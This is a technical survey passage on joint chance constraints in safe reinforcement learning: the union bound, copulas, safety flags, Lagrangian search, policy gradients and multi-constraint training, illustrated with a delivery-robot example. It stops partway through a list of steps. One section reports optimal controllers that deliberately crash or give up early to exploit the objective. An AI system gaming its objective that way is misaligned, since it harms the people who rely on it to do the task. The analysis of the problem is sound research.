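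*Distributionally Robust Joint Chance Constraints with Second-Order Moment Information* applies the idea when the designer knows only the means, covariances and possible range of the uncertain quantities. It limits the highest conditional value-at-risk over all distributions that match this information. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a review of such methods, reports that this approach did better than the union bound and the method of Chen and colleagues on a reservoir problem.

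### Modelling the dependence with a copula

If the designer is willing to assume a particular form of dependence, a copula can describe it. A copula is a function that combines the distributions of separate quantities into a joint distribution. Varagapriya, Singh and Lisser (2025), in *Convex Approximations of Random Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use the Gumbel–Hougaard copula. If condition i holds with probability u_i, all m conditions hold together with probability

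exp(−[(−ln u_1)^θ + … + (−ln u_m)^θ]^(1/θ)).

The parameter θ is at least 1. At θ = 1 the conditions are independent, and larger values mean stronger positive dependence. For ten equal conditions and a joint tolerance of 0.05, the formula gives these shares.

| θ | Violation probability allowed for each condition |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0051 |
| 2 | 0.0161 |
| 5 | 0.0318 |
| Limit as θ grows | 0.0500 |

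The potential gain is large, but so is the risk from choosing the wrong θ. If the designer assumes θ = 2 but the conditions are independent, the joint violation probability is about 0.15, three times the tolerance.

Probability also has a different meaning in this paper from the one used so far. It describes uncertainty about the running costs and, in the second half of the paper, about the transition probabilities. The constraint requires all of the policy's expected discounted costs to be within their limits at once for at least a given share of the possible sets of these parameters. For the delivery robot, the battery's power consumption might be uncertain. The constraint would then make it likely that average consumption stays within budget, but the battery could still run out on individual deliveries.

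Varagapriya and colleagues assume that the copula doesn't depend on the policy. This is a strong assumption because the policy determines how often each state and action contributes to the total costs. If two costs rise together in one part of a building and vary separately elsewhere, switching to a policy that avoids that part makes their totals less dependent. A value of θ fitted under the old policy would then allow too much risk.

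When the transition probabilities are also uncertain, the paper makes no assumption about dependence between the constraints and returns to the union bound, splitting the joint tolerance equally among them. The experiments here use 15 constraints and a joint tolerance of 0.10, so each constraint gets about 0.0067. With more uncertain transitions and less discounting, the approximations yielded no feasible policy in some of the 50 random problems.

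### When nothing is known about the dependence

If a designer knows only the separate violation probabilities, the union bound is the best possible, and only each constraint's share of the allowed risk can be improved. In *Optimized Bonferroni approximations of distributionally robust joint chance constraints*, Xie, Ahmed and Jiang (2019) optimise these shares together with the decision, rather than fixing them in advance, for constraints that must hold under every distribution in a given family. They derive conditions under which this problem is convex and tractable, for families that specify either the moments or the separate distributions of the uncertain quantities.

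How conservative the union bound is here depends on the family of distributions. If each condition depends on its own random quantities and the family allows every form of dependence between them, the bound with the best shares is exact, because the family includes the case where failures never coincide. Other families exclude that case. *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2022) considers all distributions within a set distance of the observed data. For joint constraints in which the uncertainty doesn't multiply the decision, the union bound turns the problem into an easily solved linear programme, but the result can be conservative even with the best shares.

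If a family is built around data from episodes under the old policy, a new policy may also produce a distribution outside the family, and the guarantee then no longer applies. Data on disturbances that the agent cannot influence, such as the weather, avoid this problem because the designer can keep the same family of disturbances and recalculate how each new policy responds to them.

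## Constraining the joint probability directly

A designer can constrain the joint violation probability directly instead of replacing it with a bound. The agent must then store one fact about the episode so far.

Let s_t be 1 if every condition holds at step t and 0 if the agent breaks any of them. The probability of an episode without violations is the average of a product:

P(no violation) = E[s_1 × s_2 × … × s_T].

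Dynamic programming and most reinforcement learning algorithms work with sums. They give each state a value, the total reward the agent can still expect from there, and this value must not depend on how the agent reached the state. With a product, the value does depend on how the agent got there. Suppose the delivery robot is at the edge of the restricted zone and could save time by cutting across a corner. If it has been safe so far, cutting across turns a safe delivery into a violation. If it has already entered the zone during this delivery, entering again doesn't change the joint violation probability. The best action may therefore differ between the two cases, even though the robot's position and battery charge are the same.

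### The safety flag

The safety flag adds the missing fact to the state. The flag b starts at 1, falls to 0 at the first violation of any condition and never rises again:

b_(t+1) = b_t × s_(t+1).

Its final value is 1 if the whole episode was safe and 0 otherwise, so E[b_T] is the probability of a safe episode. The joint chance constraint becomes

E[b_T] ≥ 1 − δ.

This constraint limits the average of a number that depends only on the final state, so the problem is now an ordinary constrained Markov decision process. The reformulation is exact, and an episode that breaks both conditions lowers the flag only once.

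A joint tolerance needs only one flag, however many conditions it covers, and this doubles the number of states. Separate tolerances need more flags. If an operator combines a joint limit of 0.10 with a limit of 0.05 on flat batteries, the robot needs one flag for any violation and another for the battery. This makes three copies of each state rather than four, because a flat battery also counts as a violation for the first flag. With a separate tolerance for each of m conditions, there can be up to 2^m copies, or 1,024 for ten conditions. A neural network needs only m extra inputs, but it still has to learn what to do for each combination of flags, and many combinations will rarely occur in training.

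### Dynamic programming with a flag

*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* uses the flag to find optimal policies when the transition probabilities are known. The method gives the agent a bonus of λ for ending the episode with the flag up. For a fixed λ, dynamic programming works backwards from the last step:

V_T(x, b) = λb

V_t(x, b) = max over actions a of r(x, a) + E[V_(t+1)(x′, b′)].

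Here x is the original state, r is the reward, and x′ and b′ are the next state and flag. An outer search then looks for the smallest λ whose best policy is safe enough.

For the delivery robot, a bonus for a safe delivery ranks the routes the same way as a penalty of λ for an unsafe one. The last three columns give the reward minus λ times the joint violation probability.

| Route | Reward | P(A or B broken) | λ = 5 | λ = 20 | λ = 100 |
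|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5 | 0.04 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Middle | 8 | 0.10 | 7.5 | 6.0 | −2.0 |
| Fast | 10 | 0.10 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Express | 11 | 0.20 | 10.0 | 7.0 | −9.0 |

The search is a bisection, which repeatedly halves the range that contains the right multiplier. The initial range runs from zero to the reward lost by choosing the safest policy over the most rewarding one, divided by how far the safest policy's risk falls below the tolerance. For the robot, with a tolerance of 0.10, this upper end is (11 − 5)/(0.10 − 0.04) = 100. The smallest sufficient multiplier is 10, where the fast and express routes tie. The method returns the fast route, with a reward of 10, whereas the search based on the union bound returned the middle route, with a reward of 8.

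Sometimes no single policy has a joint violation probability exactly equal to the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.07, only the slow route qualifies. The search converges to λ ≈ 83.3, where the slow and fast routes tie, and the best policy is a mixture that selects either route with equal probability before each delivery. This mixture earns 7.5 and has a joint violation probability of 0.07.

Under one joint limit, an optimal policy needs to mix at most two deterministic policies. Each deterministic policy is a point on a plot of expected reward against joint violation probability. Choosing randomly between policies can reach any point in the area between them, and every point on the upper edge of that area lies on a line between two deterministic policies. With k limits, an optimal mixture may need up to k + 1 policies.

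Mixing also ensures that the penalty method loses no reward compared with the original constraint. The error from stopping the search early is at most a quarter of the initial range, halved for each round. If the initial range is 100, the error after 20 rounds is at most 0.00003.

The flag doubles the number of states, but in each round the planner recalculates only the half in which the flag is still up. Once the flag has fallen, the best policy just maximises reward, whatever λ is, so the planner calculates that part only once. The researchers found their algorithm slightly faster than the method of Ono and colleagues, which has no flag but must recalculate every state. Both methods need a table of states, which grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the system.

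### How much the exact constraint gains

The paper compares the exact method with the count-based method of Ono and colleagues in three simulated tasks. In the first, a vehicle moves at constant speed through random disturbances, and its cost is the squared distance from a target, summed over 20 steps. The researchers divided the area into a grid of 50 × 50 cells and allowed eight directions of travel. They adjusted each method's multiplier until its policy stayed safe with probability 0.9. The exact method had an average cost of 7260, about 4% lower than the count-based method's 7580.

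This comparison favours the count, because a designer who relied on the union bound would not know the policy's true safety and would have to keep the count at or below 0.10. The 4% therefore measures only the loss from penalising every unsafe step, not the loss from overestimating the risk.

In the second task, the two losses can be measured separately. The unsafe area now lies in the middle, where costs are lowest. For a required safety of only 0.1, the exact method finds a policy with a cost of 1522. The count-based method finds one with a cost of 3330 if the designer knows each policy's true safety, and 4113 if the designer knows only the bound. So 1808 of the extra cost comes from penalising the wrong quantity during planning, and the remaining 783 comes from misjudging the finished policy's safety.

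Few designers would accept a violation in nine episodes out of ten. At a required safety of 0.6, the cost was 4122 for the exact method and 5822, or 41% more, for the count-based one. The 0.4 probability of violation this allows is still much higher than most applications would accept. These two results show that the bound can greatly increase the cost when violations are common and long, but they don't measure the increase at a tolerance of 0.01.

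In the third task, a fishery manager has to keep at least 13 units of fish for 100 steps with probability 0.75. No policy meets the union-bound constraint, which limits the expected number of unsafe steps to 0.25. Once the stock falls below 13 units, it almost never recovers, even if fishing stops, so a crash at step 40 adds about 60 unsafe steps. Such crashes could therefore happen in at most about one run in 240.

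To make the two methods comparable, the researchers again adjusted both to the same true safety, here 0.75. The exact method caught 130.13 units of fish, about 7% more than the count-based method's 121.69. The exact policy fishes harder early on, and when the stock is already in serious danger, it tries to catch whatever is left.

### Policies that fail on purpose

The fishing policy's behaviour near a crash follows from the constraint. A joint tolerance of 0.25 permits crashes in up to a quarter of all runs, whether they are accidental or deliberate. If an unsafe episode scores better on the objective than a safe one, the best policy deliberately causes crashes up to that limit.

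A milder form of the same problem occurs in the first vehicle task. Once the vehicle enters the restricted area, it keeps driving through it. The researchers conclude that their formulation suits tasks that restart many times from the same state and whose constraints no longer matter after the first violation.

Ending the episode at the first violation stops this second behaviour but can make deliberate failure more attractive. If every step has a cost, failing early avoids the cost of the remaining steps.

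Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) give a one-step example in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*. The controller chooses between an action with zero cost that always fails and an action with a cost of 1 that succeeds half the time. If the required probability of success is 0.25, the solution to the standard formulation is to choose by a fair coin toss, so half the time the controller takes the action that always fails, and the average cost is 0.5.

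They fix this by counting only the cost of safe episodes. They argue that the fuel an aeroplane burned before it crashed should not improve an airline's results. In the one-step example, always trying is now equally good, and it raises the probability of success to 0.5.

But if the average included every safe episode and no unsafe ones, the controller could lower it by crashing whenever an episode's cost was getting high. The method therefore also ignores safe episodes whose cost exceeds a threshold. In effect, it minimises the cost of the lowest-cost safe episodes that together make up the required probability. If that probability is 0.6, the other 40% of episodes don't affect the objective, whether they fail or just have a high cost.

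The controller needs the cost accumulated so far in the episode to apply the threshold, so the state must include it. In the experiments, this cost had 225 possible values, so the 2,500 positions became 562,500 states. Dynamic programming for one value of λ then took between 80 and 110 seconds.

Schmid and colleagues tested the method on a simulated delivery robot that had to reach a target with probability 0.6 while using little energy. Under the standard formulation, the robot sometimes gave up near the start and otherwise took a long, safe route. Its energy use averaged 21.8 on successful deliveries, compared with 19.7 when only safe episodes counted. The team repeated the comparison on four other courses, with 1,000 simulated runs each.

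| Course | Objective | All episodes | Failed episodes | Successful episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Standard | 9.84 | 0.96 | 16.38 |
| Simple | Safe only | 12.53 | 6.85 | 16.23 |
| Simple with slit | Standard | 9.46 | 0.68 | 16.23 |
| Simple with slit | Safe only | 11.39 | 6.75 | 14.31 |
| Zigzag | Standard | 8.47 | 0.72 | 13.30 |
| Zigzag | Safe only | 10.16 | 6.83 | 12.63 |
| Balls | Standard | 5.85 | 0.73 | 9.21 |
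| Balls | Safe only | 5.93 | 4.10 | 7.04 |

Under the standard objective, energy use in failed episodes is below 1 because the robot hardly moves. When the objective counts only safe episodes, the robot fails while attempting risky shortcuts, which use energy. Successful episodes then use 1% to 24% less energy, but the average over all episodes rises by 1% to 27%.

An operator who pays for the energy of failed deliveries would therefore lose money by switching. The remedy also does nothing to limit the damage from a failure, since it ignores the costs of failed episodes. It suits cases where failure is so bad that its running costs are irrelevant, and the tolerance δ would then normally be far below 0.4. Deliberate failures would be rarer in those cases, because they can make up at most a fraction δ of episodes.

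### Learning the policy from episodes

Without a known model, the agent has to estimate the effect of its actions on the flag from complete episodes, which is difficult because the flag gives very little feedback. Schmid and colleagues also trained their robot with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in which the robot receives the safety bonus only at the end of an episode, and only if it reached the target. They had to train it in stages. With a large λ, the robot first learned to succeed from random starting points, then from its real starting point. The algorithm then reduced λ to bring safety closer to the required level. Training took between 91 and 132 minutes, and on three of the four courses, successful episodes had a higher cost than with dynamic programming. On the course with a slit, the robot never learned to use the shortcut.

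Policy gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that improves the expected result. In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain use such a gradient for the joint probability itself:

gradient of P(no violation) = E[b_T × (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_T)],

where g_t is the gradient of log π(a_t | x_t), the direction in which the parameters must change to make the action at step t more likely. The formula holds because the probability of an episode is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's, and only the policy's depend on the parameters. The agent can therefore estimate the gradient without knowing the transition probabilities. After a safe episode, the algorithm makes all its actions slightly more likely. After an unsafe one, the safety term makes no change.

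These estimates are unbiased but noisy. Early in training, an agent might be safe in only 5% of its episodes, so the other 95% would add nothing to the safety term. Once the policy is nearly safe, almost every episode contributes to the parameter update, but most of these contributions cancel out, and only the remainder is useful signal.

A standard remedy for the second problem is to replace b_T with b_T − 1. This leaves the average unchanged because the sum of the g_t averages zero. Only unsafe episodes then change the policy, making the actions taken in them less likely. For a policy that is safe in 99% of episodes, this could reduce the variance by a factor of about 100.

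Chen, Subramanian and Paternain instead reduce the noise with a critic, a function that estimates the probability of staying safe for the rest of the episode after a given action. At each step, they replace b_T with the product of the current flag and this estimate. If the first violation in a 100-step episode occurs at step 80, the agent learns nothing from the episode with the first formula, but with the second it still learns from the actions of the first 79 steps. However, errors in the critic can bias the gradient.

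They prove that the weights in the second formula have lower variance than those in the first. The theorem leaves out the g_t, and they describe the claim that the gradient itself has lower variance as an intuition. Their experiments support this claim. In a navigation task with five obstacles and a required safety of 0.95, both versions approached the required level, but the one with a critic did so faster and varied less between runs.

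They also trained a simulated lunar lander to keep its speed below 0.9 throughout each landing with probability 0.95. The table gives the average over ten training runs, with 200 test landings for each.

| Training method | Landings that stayed below the speed limit |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 84.3% |
| Expected-cost constraint | 89.0% |
| Joint probability, no critic | 93.3% |
| Joint probability, with critic | 95.3% |

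Only the version with a critic met the requirement on average, and its reward was close to that of the unconstrained lander. The agent trained with the expected-cost constraint broke the speed limit in 11% of landings. If it had kept its expected number of unsafe steps at or below 0.05, it could not have done so in more than 5%. The higher rate must therefore come from a looser limit or from imperfect training, and it is not evidence about the union bound.

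In both versions, the policy's choice depends only on the original state, although the flag appears in the gradient. This may reduce reward, since an optimal policy can need the flag. But it prevents the policy from disregarding safety after a violation, because the policy's inputs don't indicate that one has occurred. A designer could leave the flag out of those inputs for this reason.

The algorithm guarantees only that, in the long run, the safety probability averaged over all the policies that training produces is at least 1 − δ. With a tolerance δ of 0.10, every second policy could break a condition in 20% of episodes if the others never did, and the last policy could be one of the unsafe ones. An operator could achieve the average by saving all the policies and choosing one at random for each episode, or could test individual policies and keep one that is safe enough. The proof that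 the rewards are close to optimal assumes that the algorithm nearly solves the penalised problem before each change of the multiplier, but the experiments took only one gradient step.

A model of the environment can supply a less noisy gradient. In *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System*, Peng, Mu and colleagues (2020) use the derivatives of a dynamics model to improve the reward and the probability of safety together, adjusting the weights on the two during training. They report that in a simulated car-following task, their method converged about five times as fast as earlier reinforcement learning methods. The flag itself has no useful derivative, because a very small change in an action almost never changes its value, so these methods need a smooth substitute for it. If the model or the substitute is inaccurate, the policy's real violation probability can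 differ from the training target.

### Flipping between two actions

The optimal mixture for a joint limit chooses between two policies once, before the episode. In *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) study policies that choose randomly between two actions in every state, with actions and probabilities that can depend on the state. They prove that some optimal policy has this form if the reward, the dynamics and the safety limit vary continuously. The reason is similar to the one for mixtures of policies. Each action in a state has an expected reward and a probability of staying safe, and a random choice between two actions can do as well as the best mixture of more actions.

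Their constraint instead requires the agent, from every safe state, to stay safe for the next T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. This protects the agent wherever it is, but the tolerance δ applies afresh at each step, as it does for a controller that replans after every step. The probability of a violation during an episode longer than T steps can therefore exceed δ.

Randomisation can greatly increase the reward. In a simulation by Shen and colleagues, a point moved towards a goal past several dangerous regions. The best deterministic policy they found took a detour and earned 0.8667 on average. A flipping policy sometimes crossed between the regions and kept further away from them on its other runs. It earned an average of 1.8259 with the same risk, since both policies entered a dangerous region in 17% of runs. The advantage disappeared at a violation probability of about 22%, where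 the deterministic policy could also cross between the regions.

The practical training method limits expected cost instead of constraining the joint probability directly. It uses an existing algorithm to train several policies with different cost limits, then solves a small linear programme to select two of them and the probability of using each. Shen and colleagues prove that a limit on the discounted count guarantees their joint constraint if the discount factor is large enough and T is small enough, but they give no way to calculate suitable values. In the Safety Gym benchmark, flipping between policies increased the reward at the same expected cost, but only over ranges of the limit where loosening it raises the reward at an increasing rate.

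The published algorithm also tosses its coin at every step, while the linear programme uses each policy's average results over complete episodes. Those averages are correct if the agent chooses one policy at the start and keeps it. If one policy passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, choosing between them at every step could steer the agent into it. Tossing the coin once per episode avoids this problem and makes the linear programme exact, apart from errors in its estimates.

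### Missions without a fixed end

The safety flag's final value is easy to use when an episode has a last step. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) extends the approach to systems that run indefinitely by adding a second flag, which is 1 only at the step of the first violation. The joint constraint then becomes a limit on the expected sum of this second flag over all time, without discounting.

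Such a constraint is very hard to satisfy. If an agent that has been safe so far breaks a condition with probability 0.001 at every step, the probability of a violation is 0.63 within 1,000 steps and 0.99 within 5,000. Over unlimited time, a violation is certain. A policy can meet a tolerance below 1 only if the probability of a first violation at step t shrinks fast enough for the sum over all steps to stay within the tolerance.

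The paper shows that this can happen even if the disturbances have no upper limit. Suppose the system must keep its squared distance from a target below 1, and a controller at least halves the average squared distance at each step. By Markov's inequality, the probability of a violation at step t is at most the starting squared distance times 0.5^t. These probabilities add up to at most twice the starting value, so a system that starts at a squared distance of 0.05 has at most a 0.10 probability of ever violating the constraint. The repeated halving requires disturbances that fade over time or as the system approaches its target, so the result would not cover a robot that faces the same random gusts every day.

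The paper's algorithm alternates between dynamic programming and updates of the multiplier. According to the paper, it converges to a single deterministic policy that is optimal and safe enough, whereas earlier guarantees concern mixtures or averages over training. This can't be true of every problem, because the delivery robot in the four-route example needs a coin toss at a tolerance of 0.07. The result must therefore depend on properties that this example lacks. For continuous states, a neural network learns the value function in advance, which makes the controller faster to run but adds approximation error.

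### Safety values without a tolerance

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, combine reward and safety in one value function and use neither a multiplier nor a tolerance. Their method starts from a safety margin, a number that is negative when the agent breaks a condition. With several conditions, a designer could use the smallest of their margins. The safety value of a state then estimates the smallest margin that the agent will have from that point on. When the discount factor is close to 1, the rule for the combined value is approximately

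joint value = min(reward now + expected joint value of the next state, safety value).

The safety value caps the joint value. If the current policy is heading for a violation, its safety value is negative, so the joint value is negative however much reward the agent would collect. This works well only if the margin and the total reward are on similar scales. If margins never exceed 0.5 and a good episode earns a reward of 200, the cap applies almost everywhere and the agent has little incentive to pursue the task.

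Rao and colleagues prove that the rule converges if either the policy or the safety values stay fixed. Learning both together is harder because a small change in the joint values can switch the best action and abruptly change the safety values. They therefore update the safety values faster than the joint values and prove convergence for problems with finitely many states, actions and disturbances.

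In theory, the resulting policy keeps the agent safe at all times, even if an adversary chooses the disturbances. This guarantee is stronger than any joint chance constraint with a positive tolerance, but it only helps in states from which permanent safety is possible. Every route in the delivery example breaks a condition in at least 4% of deliveries, so none would qualify, and the method has no parameter that would let an operator accept violations in 10% of deliveries. The neural-network version, JointSAC, loses the exact guarantee. Its violation rates were near zero in simulated control tasks with adversarial disturbances, but an operator with a tolerance of δ would still have to measure the rate.

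## What joint safety costs in reward

The delivery robot earns a reward of 11 if the tolerance of 0.10 applies to each condition separately. It earns 7.5 if the designer sets a joint tolerance of 0.10 and enforces it through the union bound with equal shares. Less than a third of this loss comes from joint safety itself, which excludes the express route and lowers the reward from 11 to 10. Replacing the joint limit with the union bound counts some deliveries twice and lowers the reward to 8. Fixing equal shares in advance lowers it to 7.5.

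A fourth loss occurs if the training algorithm doesn't find the best policy that the constraints permit. An algorithm that settled on the slow route would earn 5, which is 2.5 less than the best permitted policy.

Each of the first three steps only removes available policies, so none of these losses can be negative, and they add up to the total loss.

How the total divides depends on the tolerance. The table gives the best reward when the robot may choose its route at random.

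| Tolerance δ | Separate limits of δ | Joint limit | Union bound, best shares | Union bound, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.50 | 5.83 | 5.50 | 5.42 |
| 0.10 | 11.00 | 10.00 | 8.00 | 7.50 |
| 0.16 | 11.00 | 10.60 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.20 | 11.00 | 11.00 | 11.00 | 11.00 |

At 0.10, the union bound reduces reward more than any other step. At 0.05, the joint requirement accounts for 80% of the lost reward, and tightening the bound could recover at most 0.33.

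These proportions are specific to the robot. In the reservoir study by Van Ackooij and colleagues, the joint requirement reduced the objective by only about 3%. In one of Schmid and colleagues' vehicle tasks, the bound more than doubled the cost at a very loose tolerance.

### The price of tolerance

V(δ) is the highest expected reward under a joint tolerance of δ. The multiplier λ is the slope of V, the reward gained per unit of extra tolerance. For the robot, λ is 83.3 when δ is between 0.04 and 0.10, because extra tolerance lets the robot replace slow deliveries with fast ones. Between 0.10 and 0.20, λ is 10, because the robot can now only replace fast deliveries with express ones. Above 0.20, λ is zero.

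Tightening the tolerance δ from 0.10 to 0.09 lowers the reward by 0.83, while loosening it to 0.11 raises the reward by only 0.10. A designer who can put a figure on the harm could use this difference to choose δ. If a failed delivery does damage equal to 20 units of reward, the best tolerance is 0.10, because each extra unit of tolerance adds 83.3 units of reward below that point and only 10 above it.

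If the agent may mix policies, each further cut in the tolerance δ loses at least as much reward as the last cut of the same size. This is because an even mixture of the best policies for two tolerances meets the average of those tolerances and earns the average of the two rewards, which makes V concave. Without mixing, V rises in steps. The robot earns 5 for every tolerance from 0.04 up to 0.10, then jumps to 10, so no single rate describes how much reward a little more tolerance adds.

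A multiplier also measures only how fast reward rises as its own constraint loosens. At a tolerance of 0.15, the multiplier is 33.3 for the union bound but 10 for the joint limit. A designer who trains with the union bound and uses its multiplier would overestimate how much reward the robot could gain from a looser joint tolerance.

### Conditions that cost nothing and conditions that cannot be met

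Adding a condition never raises the best achievable reward, and it leaves that reward unchanged when the other conditions imply the new one. For example, a joint limit that covers the restricted zone already covers a smaller danger area inside it, so adding the danger area as a condition excludes no policy. A condition that the others don't imply can also leave the reward unchanged, if the best policy under the existing conditions breaks it only in episodes that already count as violations.

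Under the union bound, adding an implied condition can still lower reward. Suppose the robot enters the danger area on 2% of deliveries by the middle, fast and express routes, and never by the slow one. The middle route's joint violation probability is still 0.10, but its expected count rises to 0.12 because the same failure is counted twice. This double counting alone lowers the robot's best reward from 8 to 7.25, since it must now take the slow route on a quarter of its deliveries and the middle route on the rest.

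It isn't always obvious whether one limit implies another. In *MDPO*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a simulated robot hand under two limits on the same safety cost, one on the total over an episode and one on the largest cost at any step. They note that neither limit necessarily implies the other. Ignoring discounting, the largest cost in an episode is never more than the total, so a limit of 0.05 on the average total makes a limit of 0.10 on the average largest cost redundant. The total is also at most the number of steps times the largest cost, so in a 100-step episode the same limit of 0.10 on the largest cost makes any limit of 10 or more on the total redundant. If the limit on the total is 1 instead, each limit can exclude policies that the other permits.

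If the cost is always 0 or 1, the largest cost in an episode is 1 exactly when the agent breaks the condition at least once. The average of this maximum across episodes is therefore the violation probability, and the running maximum that Zhou and colleagues add to the state carries the same information as the safety flag.

Adding a condition can also make the task infeasible. Suppose the robot must also arrive on time, and it is late on 40% of slow deliveries, 20% of middle ones, 5% of fast ones and 2% of express ones. If lateness never occurs in the same delivery as another failure, the joint violation probabilities become 0.44, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.22. No route meets a tolerance of 0.10, and neither does any mixture, since a mixture can do no better than the best route in it. The fast route fails on all three conditions together even though it meets the tolerance for lateness alone and for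 the two original conditions together.

The reward lost to joint safety is not a reliable guide to how close the conditions are to becoming impossible to satisfy. With the original two conditions, the loss stays at 83.3 as the tolerance falls to 0.04, and below that no policy satisfies both. The Lagrangian method then has no solution to find, and it keeps raising the multiplier until training ends.

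### A limit on what the stand-in can cost

The concavity of V also limits how much reward an expected-count constraint can lose compared with the joint constraint it replaces. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain prove such a limit in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*. They number the steps from 0 to T, so an episode here has T + 1 steps. Let P* be the best reward under the joint constraint and P̂ the best reward when the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ. Then

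P̂ ≤ P* ≤ P̂ + λδT/(T + 1).

The left side holds because every policy that meets the count constraint also meets the joint one. For the right side, an episode has at most T + 1 unsafe steps, so a policy with a joint violation probability of at most δ has an expected count of at most (T + 1)δ. Loosening the count limit from δ to (T + 1)δ therefore admits every policy that the joint constraint permits. Since the price of tolerance never rises as the limit loosens, this extra allowance of Tδ raises the best achievable reward by at most Tδ times the price at the original limit.

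The value of λ depends on the units of the constraint. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain constrain the average fraction of safe steps, so their λ is the reward per unit of that fraction, which is T + 1 times the reward per unit of expected count. If an episode has 100 steps, δ is 0.10 and the reward per unit of expected count is 2, then λ is 200 and the limit is 200 × 0.10 × 99/100 = 19.8. Using 2 instead of 200 would give 0.198, which is a hundred times too small.

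The theorem assumes that the policy can represent any choice of action probabilities in every state. With a flexible approximation, such as a large neural network, the limit has an extra error term that shrinks as the network grows. The theorem also compares the best policies under each constraint, so it doesn't cover losses from imperfect training.

The argument concerns a single safe set, and a designer can merge m conditions into one so that each unsafe step counts once. If breaches of each condition are counted separately, an episode can contain up to m(T + 1) of them. The same argument then limits the loss to (m(T + 1) − 1)δ times the reward lost per unit reduction in the expected count.

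The delivery robot has two conditions and makes one decision, so its loss is at most δ times the price. At a tolerance of 0.05, the price is 50, which gives a limit of 2.5, while the true loss is 0.33. At 0.10, the lowest valid price is 33.3, which gives a limit of 3.33, while the true loss is 2. This second limit is useless because the loss can't exceed 3 anyway. The robot earns 8 under the union bound and would earn only 11 with no constraints.

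The limit is generally informative when it is well below the gap between P̂ and the reward without constraints. Long episodes make it less informative, because the proof allows for violations that last from the first step to the last. If unsafe episodes contain at most L unsafe steps on average under every policy that the joint constraint permits, T can be replaced with L − 1 in the limit by the same argument. A task that ends at the first violation has L = 1, so the count constraint loses nothing.

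If complete safety is achievable in a problem with finitely many states and actions, the reward lost to joint safety has an upper bound that falls to zero as the tolerance δ does. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain make the weaker observation that the two problems coincide at δ = 0, and they warn that λ changes with δ.

They tested the limit on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal past obstacles. They trained policies with a range of fixed penalties, then measured reward and the share of safe episodes over 500 runs. At the same level of safety, penalising the joint violation probability generally earned more reward than penalising the number of violations. With five obstacles and a flexible policy, the limit was often well above the joint method's reward, but the gap narrowed as safety increased. With one large obstacle, longer episodes and a much cruder policy, the gap did not visibly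 narrow. That policy doesn't satisfy the theorem's main assumption, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover that experiment.

### When training misses the best permitted policy

In a realistic task, nobody knows the highest reward a policy can earn within the safety limits, so it is difficult to measure how much reward is lost in training. Comparing two policies can give a lower bound. If one policy satisfies every limit and another earns less reward under the same limits, the second falls short of the best permitted reward by at least the difference. The higher-reward policy must satisfy the limits, because otherwise its extra reward may come from violating them.

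In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) trained a video-game character to reach a goal under five constraints. The character could spend at most 40% of its steps off the ground, 10% looking away from a marker, and 1% each in lava, above a speed limit and below a minimum energy level. When they imposed one constraint at a time and trained for 3 million steps, the character met it and still reached the goal. When they imposed all five and trained for 10 million steps, the character met the constraints but abandoned the goal.

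Adding a sixth constraint, that the agent reach its goal in 99% of episodes, led the agent to complete the task while meeting the other five. So a policy that satisfied all five constraints and reached the goal had existed from the start, but the earlier training had failed to find it. An extra constraint can't raise the best achievable reward, but here it helped the algorithm find a better policy.

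The way Roy and colleagues weighted the constraints helps explain the failure. They scale the constraint multipliers so that, together with the weight on the reward, they sum to one. The multiplier for constraint k is proportional to exp(z_k), where z_k grows while the agent violates that constraint. If the reward's own parameter is 0 and one constraint has z = 3, the reward gets about 4.7% of the total weight. If five constraints have z = 3, it gets about 1%. An agent that has found a safe but useless behaviour then has little incentive to leave it, especially if it would have to pass through unsafe policies to reach a better one.

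The best version weights the reward by either its own weight or the success constraint's weight, whichever is larger. The success constraint's weight grows while the agent fails to reach the goal, so the agent learns from the detailed reward for getting closer instead of only from a signal on arrival. The agent learned the task much faster with this version, which also worked in a larger game world with four constraints and up to 50 million training steps.

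In another test, Roy and colleagues required the agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible, and replaced this with a feasible constraint after 7.5 million steps. Training remained stable when they scaled the weights, but without scaling, the multiplier kept growing, the agent's value estimates diverged and its performance collapsed.

Choosing penalties by hand worked less well as the number of constraints grew. Roy and colleagues tried seven penalty weights for each constraint, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the reward. With two constraints, 2 of 49 training runs produced a policy that performed well and satisfied every constraint, but none of the 343 runs with three constraints did.

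These results are per-step rates, which provide little information about the joint violation probability. Roy and colleagues do not report the share of episodes with any violation.

### Constraints that repeat or oppose each other

Training can also go wrong because of how the constraints interact. Policy gradient methods calculate a separate direction of improvement for each constraint. In *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) compare these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. They call two constraints redundant if the similarity is above a chosen threshold and conflicting if it is below a second, negative threshold. If a car is drifting out of its lane towards another vehicle, staying in the lane and avoiding a collision require almost the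 same correction, while a minimum speed may require the opposite one.

"Redundant" here describes two constraints under the current policy and doesn't mean that one implies the other. The same constraints can conflict at another point in training.

The standard Lagrangian update adds up all the weighted gradients. Redundant constraints then push the policy twice in the same direction and make it too cautious, while conflicting ones can hold it in place near its starting point. Gradient shaping changes the update in four steps:

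1. Put the constraints in random order and keep the first.
2. Go through the others, keeping each one only if it is neither redundant nor conflicting with any constraint already kept.
3. Choose one of the kept constraints at random.
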